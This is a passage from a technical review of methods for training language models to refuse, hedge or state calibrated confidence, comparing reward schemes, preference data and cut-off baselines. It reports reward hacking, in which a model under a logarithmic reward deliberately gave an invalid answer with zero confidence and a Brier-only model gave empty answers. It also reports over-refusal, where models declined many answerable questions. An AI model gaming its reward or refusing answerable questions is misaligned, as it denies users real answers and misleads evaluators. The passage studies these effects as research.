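KARL produces more right answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. Per 100 questions, it adds 7.8 right answers and 5.2 wrong ones on Llama, and 14.4 right and 19.1 wrong on Qwen. If a right answer earns 1 point, KARL scores higher than the fixed reward on Llama when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5 points, and on Qwen when it is below 0.75. With the fixed reward's own penalty of 1, KARL scores higher on Llama and lower on Qwen.

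Part of the difference is a lower answering threshold. Suppose the other seven samples in a group all attempt the question, each with the same chance $p$ of being right. A refusal then earns 1 only if all seven fail, which has probability $(1-p)^7$, so refusing beats answering only when $(1-p)^7$ is greater than $p$. The break-even point is about 20%, compared with 50% for the fixed reward. It rises as refusals become more common, because fewer attempts remain that could be right. So besides preventing the early drift, KARL penalizes errors less relative to refusals.

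The mixture in the first stage was necessary. Without the simple reward, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly and declined 50.0%, close to its result with the fixed three-value reward. With only the simple reward in the first stage, the model stopped refusing and never started again, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model no longer produces.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-value reward but adjusts how strongly it acts. It adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of every refusal, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in a group that are right. The added term is +1 if all the attempts failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded. The threshold stays at 50%, but training favors refusal more strongly below it and discourages refusal more strongly above it.

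They make the adjustment after computing the advantages because raising the reward for refusing on a hard question also raises the group's average, which weakens the push toward a rare right answer. When they changed the reward itself instead, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and the F1 score for refusals, which combines precision and recall, rose by only 0.15.

The evidence for TIAR is thin. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should often decline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a higher F1 score with TIAR than with the plain three-value reward on 17 of 31 datasets. Each method had one training run, and if TIAR had no effect, it would still win on at least 17 datasets more than a third of the time. The abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the main results, which show one dataset per category, it was best or joint best in two for Llama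 and three for Qwen3-8B.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

None of these rewards distinguishes a bare "I don't know" from a refusal that tells the user what the problem is. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give credit for the explanation. Their questions are clear but lack something needed for an answer. In one example, a mathematics problem defines $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$, but never mentions $y$ again. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are as follows:

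| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal without a correct explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| Refusal with a correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small verifier model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of good refusals and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and needless refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4%.

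The reward for explaining accounts for only a small part of this. Without it, the model still correctly explained 50.2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 37.0% after SFT alone. The penalty for needless refusals mattered more. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions, but also 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on those fell to 46.1%.

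This scheme doesn't directly apply to gaps in a model's own knowledge. On an answerable question, a wrong guess earns 0 and a refusal earns −1, so a model that identifies the question as answerable but lacks the answer scores best by guessing. To train honesty about the date of a bridge, a developer would have to keep the credit for explaining and penalize errors on answerable questions more than refusals.

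### Rewards for stated confidence

A reward for refusing teaches a model only which side of a threshold an answer falls on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. Write $o$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is smallest when the model states $q = p$, so the reward favors honesty about confidence. The average reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

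Not every honest-looking score has both properties. The logarithmic score replaces the squared penalty with $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It too is best at $q = p$. Consider an answer with a 25% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.25:

- Under the Brier version, a right answer earns $1 - 0.75^2 = 0.4375$ and a wrong one $-0.25^2 = -0.0625$. The average is +0.06.
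- Under the logarithmic version, a right answer earns $1 + \log 0.25 = -0.386$ and a wrong one $\log 0.75 = -0.288$. The average is −0.31.

A model can also give an answer it knows is wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns exactly 0 under both versions. This scores lower than an honest attempt under the Brier version and higher under the logarithmic one.

| Chance of being right | Brier version, honest | Logarithmic version, honest | Deliberate error, confidence 0 |
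|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.01 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 25% | +0.06 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.56 | +0.19 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.81 | +0.57 | 0 |

With the logarithmic version, the deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than an honest answer until the chance of being right reaches about 65%. A larger bonus for right answers would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus removes the threshold for any score of this kind with a bounded penalty.

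They tested the exploit on a toy task with Qwen2.5-7B. The model received up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to answer "−1", which isn't one of the options, with confidence 0 on nearly every question. Its accuracy was 0% and its calibration error 0.00. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The prompt made the exploit easy to find because it included the instruction that the model could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure.

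The exploit didn't appear on HotpotQA. The training questions there came with eight passages, from which the experimenters had removed none, one or both of the two needed for the answer. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
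| Half a point for refusing | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6% | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The logarithmic reward did slightly worse than the Brier reward, but the model kept making real attempts. Both gave much better calibration than the reward for refusing. That comparison is a little unfair, because the model trained to refuse had never been trained to state a confidence and was told not to refuse at test time.

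The risk remains on ordinary questions. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with only the Brier term and no reward for correct answers, it gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its calibration score was perfect, but none of its answers were correct. Training only the part of the output that stated the confidence prevented this. A reward for error-free answers can similarly teach a model to write very little.

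### Where the penalty goes in preference data

Pairs have no place for a penalty, but builders set one anyway, through the mix of pairs and the knowledge threshold.

Suppose a builder pairs each sampled answer with a refusal, preferring right answers to the refusal and the refusal to wrong answers. The earlier formula for the odds of refusing then puts the break-even point at 50%, the same as with a penalty of 1. As with hedges, the builder can move this point by counting some pairs more than once. Counting each pair with a wrong answer $c$ times moves it to $c/(1+c)$, so three copies give the same break-even point as a penalty of 3.

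The knowledge threshold does the same job more crudely. Each labelling rule has a point at which a question is equally likely to count as known or unknown, and that point corresponds to a penalty:

| Labels | A question is known if | Even chance of the label at | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, main experiments | 10 of 10 samples are right | 93% | 14 |
| *Alignment for Honesty* | at least 1 of 10 is right | 7% | 0.07 |
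| *TruthRL*, pairs for DPO | at least 1 of 256 is right | 0.3% | 0.003 |

These datasets are all meant to promote honesty, yet the first implies a penalty for one error as large as the reward for 14 right answers, and the last implies almost no penalty. The figures are calculated as if the samples were independent and don't account for the mix, which can shift the behaviour further.

The bottom row matters for the only direct comparison of the two approaches. On four question sets with documents, Wei and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 51.1% of questions wrongly after DPO and 18.8% after training with the three-value reward. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the error rate to 31.7% after three rounds, but it rose to 42.8% after a fourth. Wei and colleagues attribute the reward's advantage over DPO to learning from fresh answers throughout training instead of a fixed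 dataset. But the two methods also differed in when they favored a refusal. The pairs did so only where all 256 samples had failed, and elsewhere favored right answers over wrong ones, so 
only the reward trained the model to decline a question it got right one time in ten. A fairer test would use pairs that favor a refusal whenever the model is right less than half the time.

A clear practical advantage of a penalty is that nobody has to label questions as known or unknown. Wei and colleagues tried adding such labels to the three-value reward, giving an extra point for refusing questions the model never answered correctly in 256 samples. The average score, right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes, which is also a problem for pair labels.

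Pairs about stated confidence need the same kind of weighting. If a model can state either 60% or 90%, stating 90% earns a higher expected Brier reward only when the chance of being right is above 75%, the midpoint. If the pairs prefer "90%" on right answers and "60%" on wrong ones, the builder would have to count the wrong-answer pairs three times to get the same threshold. Two numbers with a different midpoint would need a different weight.

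The choice of training questions still matters with graded rewards. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with KARL on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a right answer, so refusing almost never earned a reward. On Natural Questions, the trained model declined 0.5% of the questions and got 51.0% wrong. When trained on questions it had answered correctly only about 10% of the time, it declined 38.6% and got 18.4% wrong.

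## Telling calibration from a general habit of refusing or hedging

A model that learns to refuse more often will usually make fewer errors, whether the developer uses pairs or graded rewards. That would happen even if it refused at random, so a lower error rate doesn't show that the model has learned which questions it can't answer. Hedging poses the same problem. A few simple controls can distinguish calibration from a general habit of refusing or hedging, and some published results look quite different with those controls applied.

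### The score for always refusing

The easiest control is to calculate the score a model would get by giving the same response to every question. Cheng and colleagues' truthful rate gives credit for refusing questions the model can't answer, so the score of a model that refuses everything equals the proportion of those questions in the test.

| Test set | Always refusing | Instruction only | Best trained model |
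|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54.95% | 66.93% | 78.96% |
| Natural Questions | 75.35% | 61.47% | 72.30% |
| Invented entities | 100% | 91.67% | 98.96% |

On TriviaQA, the best trained model scores 24 points higher than always refusing would. On Natural Questions, every trained model scores lower than always refusing would, although training improved the score by up to 10.8 points over the instruction.

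The model that scored 72.30% refused about 76% of the unknown questions. If all its right answers were to known questions, it refused at most 38% of those, so its refusals did depend on what it knew. The problem is the score, because on this test set a model that never answers scores higher than one that can partly tell what it knows.

In the *Divide-Then-Align* retrieval experiment with four groups of questions, a model that always refused would score about 34%. This estimate comes from the full test pools of Sun and colleagues, in which neither the model nor the passages had the answer to 5,701 of 16,955 questions. Because so few questions were unsupported, always answering is the stronger baseline. The starting model, which never refused, scored 46.2%, and the trained model scored 64.1%.

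If a model refused at random, its refusal precision would equal the share of unknown questions. In *Divide-Then-Align*, refusal precision was 61.7%, well above the 34% of questions that were unknown. For the SFT model of Cheng and colleagues on TriviaQA, the figures were 71% and 55%, so even that heavily over-refusing model's refusals were to some extent selective.

### Perfect calibration that separates nothing

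A constant baseline for stated confidence is a model that gives the same confidence for every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes one that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. The table compares it with an invented model that has the same accuracy.

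| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for half the answers and 30% for the rest, both accurate | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

A model that gives every answer the same confidence can have the same calibration error as one that is more confident when it is right, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score can distinguish them, but only if their accuracy is similar. A model with accuracy $p$ that always states confidence $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, so a model that is right 90% of the time gets 0.09 even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

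Training can produce a model very close to this constant one. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to state a confidence that matched an estimate of each answer's chance of being right. In two of three training runs, the model gave 29% for about 99% of its answers. The Brier score still improved by 0.30 on average across the three runs, because the original model had claimed near-certainty almost everywhere. But the stated confidence ranked answers far worse than the estimates used in training, with an AUROC 0.29 lower. Accepting only answers with at least 75% stated confidence would have been no more useful to a user than a model that always refuses. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different confidence values, and applying the 75% cut-off to that model did beat constant refusal.

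### Comparing models that answer equally many questions

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first looks better if we count wrong answers as a share of all questions (0.05% against 8%), but the second looks better if we count right answers (72% against 5%). *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain that neither score measures which model is better at choosing what to decline. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

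A fair comparison therefore fixes coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and compares error rates. It can also fix the error rate and compare how many right answers survive, as Yona and colleagues recommend. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it has to give up 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95 or more. They put the AUROC of most published methods for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. Readers should therefore be suspicious when a model becomes much more accurate on the questions it attempts while losing almost no right answers, unless it has also become better at answering.

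The natural baseline for such a comparison is the model before training, with a simple cut-off that withholds any answer whose confidence is too low. This is the same kind of control as cutting every date to the year in the experiment on levels of detail. Sun and colleagues included cut-offs on their starting model. The best one, based on agreement between samples, reached 51.4% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the trained model. Judging by the published scores, however, the starting model with this cut-off declined only about a tenth of the questions, while the trained model declined over a third, so part of the gap comes from declining more often.

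Refusal precision, the share of refusals that were correct, is better evidence here. It was 58.4% for the confidence cut-off and 61.7% for the trained model, which declined nearly four times as many questions. A cut-off removes the least confident answers first, so its precision would normally fall if it declined more. The trained model's slightly higher precision therefore suggests a real improvement.

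### Refusal without training for it

Zhang and colleagues matched coverage exactly, and their results cast doubt on training models to refuse at all. They compared cut-offs with three trained methods. R-Tuning uses SFT, while TruthRL (the three-value reward from the previous section) and UCPO use reinforcement learning. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory.

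Their analysis splits the error rate among answered questions into parts:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $c$ is the coverage and $r_0$ is the share of all questions that the starting model got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of errors training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of answered questions. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of refusals that fall on questions the starting model got wrong.

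For example, suppose a starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. With a cut-off, it declines 30, of which 24 would have been wrong, leaving 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If a trained model declines equally well but also corrects five of the remaining errors, its error rate is 11 in 70, or 16%. All of this improvement comes from better answers, although it can look like better refusing.

Something very similar happened with TruthRL. The table shows $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. The figure for random refusals is calculated from the published results.

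| How the system chose what to decline | Refusals on questions the starting model got wrong |
|---|---|
| At random | 55% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 59% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 75% |
| Semantic entropy | 85% |
| TruthRL | 84% |

Semantic entropy is computed by sampling ten more answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how spread out the answers are across the groups. A cut-off on this measure chose which questions to refuse just as well as TruthRL did, without any training. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, because reinforcement learning had improved its answers. The choice of baseline matters, because a cut-off on word probabilities did poorly, and compared with that alone, TruthRL would have looked far better at recognising its own errors.

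Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly, with no reward for refusing, and applied a cut-off afterwards. For this they used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the answer is right. These are average error rates among answered questions, at the coverage of each trained method:

| Method trained to refuse | Its error rate | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, then probe |
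|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

The untrained model with a cut-off already beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Accuracy training combined with a probe beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three settings of the refusal reward, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower.

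A cut-off also lets a developer change how many questions the model answers without having to retrain it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for refusing, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine cases.

They say the results don't argue against training for refusal, which seems right. None of the three methods used preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how DPO on pairs of refusals and answers would compare. Cut-offs also have drawbacks, since semantic entropy needs ten extra samples per question and a probe needs answers marked right or wrong. But a developer who claims that preference pairs have taught a model to recognize what it doesn't know should now have to show that the model does better than a good cut-off applied to a model equally well trained to answer.

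### New questions and new wording

A confidence cut-off can fail when the questions change. Moon asked 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whether their own answers were true, then used answers marked right or wrong to convert the responses into probabilities. When the marked answers came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, answering only at a probability of 75% or higher let through so many errors that it scored worse than refusing every question. Testing only on questions from the same dataset as the marked answers would have missed this failure. With the datasets swapped, the cut-off was too cautious but still useful.

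Trained refusals can depend on wording that has nothing to do with knowledge. Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold given in the prompt, which was either 50% or 90% in training. At a threshold of 75%, which was not in the training data, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 93%.

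Even without such training, a high refusal rate may be caused by the prompt's format. Moon tested the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state a confidence threshold and the scoring in the instructions. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 models scored lower than they would have by refusing every question. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, the rate fell by 0.8 points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should produce more refusals. The models were refusing because the prompt offered refusal as a reply, and the threshold had almost no effect on how often they refused.

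Testing on new questions also can't show whether a model is judging its own knowledge or has learned which questions are hard for models in general. *Divide-Then-Align* and most similar experiments don't distinguish between the two. Moon tested this by training OLMo 3 on labels made for a different model. It chose which questions to answer about as well as the version trained on OLMo's own labels, so Moon concluded that the model had learned which questions are generally hard, not what it knows itself. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own labels, in a single training run. The distinction matters because a model that has learned only general difficulty will refuse questions about obscure facts it happens to know.

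### Random pairs as a control

Developers who filter their preference pairs also need to compare the result with a random selection of the same size. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) included this control for a different task, deciding whether social media posts are sexist. Six people labelled each post, and each pair used the majority's label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. The filter ranked pairs mainly by how strongly the labellers agreed.

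With GPT-4o, DPO on the top 30% of pairs reached an F1 score of 0.821, the same as with all 5,536 pairs. The task didn't need all the pairs, and choosing them with the filter made no detectable difference. The top half of the ranking scored 0.819 and a random half scored 0.814, a difference well within chance (p = 0.69). The differences were within chance in all five comparisons of this kind, and random selection was slightly ahead in two.

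Data quality still mattered at the extreme, since training only on posts that had split the labellers evenly lowered the score from the untrained model's 0.724 to 0.653. Selecting only unanimous posts could also lower the score. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.512 when trained on 554 pairs from unanimous posts and 0.543 when trained on the same number from random posts, perhaps because the unanimous set lacked the harder cases in the test.

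Wang and colleagues also adjusted how much evidence the untrained Llama model needed before calling a post sexist. Changing this threshold raised its score to 0.604, compared with 0.596 after DPO on all the pairs at the default threshold, so it helped Llama at least as much as DPO did. GPT-4o scored 0.826 with training, but only 0.764 with the best possible threshold and no training.

The experiment gives a reason to doubt any filter that has only been shown to work better than training on unfiltered data, including filters that remove questions on the border between what the model knows and doesn't know. It doesn't show that filters for honesty data are useless, because the task's training data contains no refusals.

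### Whether hedges help the people who read them

A hedge is useful if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separated the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging in the right places. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks and places it. The 210 participants read the messages and said whether they would accept each move. The results below are for the 167 who could not see the board. Only 36% of the moves were right.

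Participants saw one of several versions of the AI's messages. One version added a precise description of the piece the AI had picked, and two others added hedges to that description. In one of these two, the researchers hedged only wrong moves, and about half of those. In the other, the message included a hedge whenever the AI's stated probabilities were spread widely over the pieces.

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
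|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a description | 79% | 57% |
| With a description and hedges on errors | 74% | 36% |
| With a description and the AI's own hedges | 60% | 50% |

Acceptance of the wrong moves that carried the researchers' hedges fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of the wrong moves that carried the AI's own hedges fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance (p = 0.22). The AI also hedged on some right moves, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves it didn't hedge on rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, so the lack of a hedge may have reassured people.

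The AI's overall rate of hedging looked reasonable because the researchers had set the cut-off so that it would hedge about as often as it erred across all the recordings (51% against 52%). But on the moves in the study, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% expected from random hedging.

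Participants judged recorded moves in a visual puzzle, so the effects may differ in size for factual questions. Poelitz and colleagues warn that a model's own hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weak, since the overall differences from the description alone were not statistically significant, but there was no clear benefit either. If the study had reported only how often people accepted wrong moves, the AI's hedges would have looked successful, because that figure fell from 57% to 50%. But acceptance of right moves fell more, from 79% to 60%. In the small reader test of LACIE, by contrast, nearly all of the fall was in acceptance of wrong answers, as should happen when hedges are well placed.
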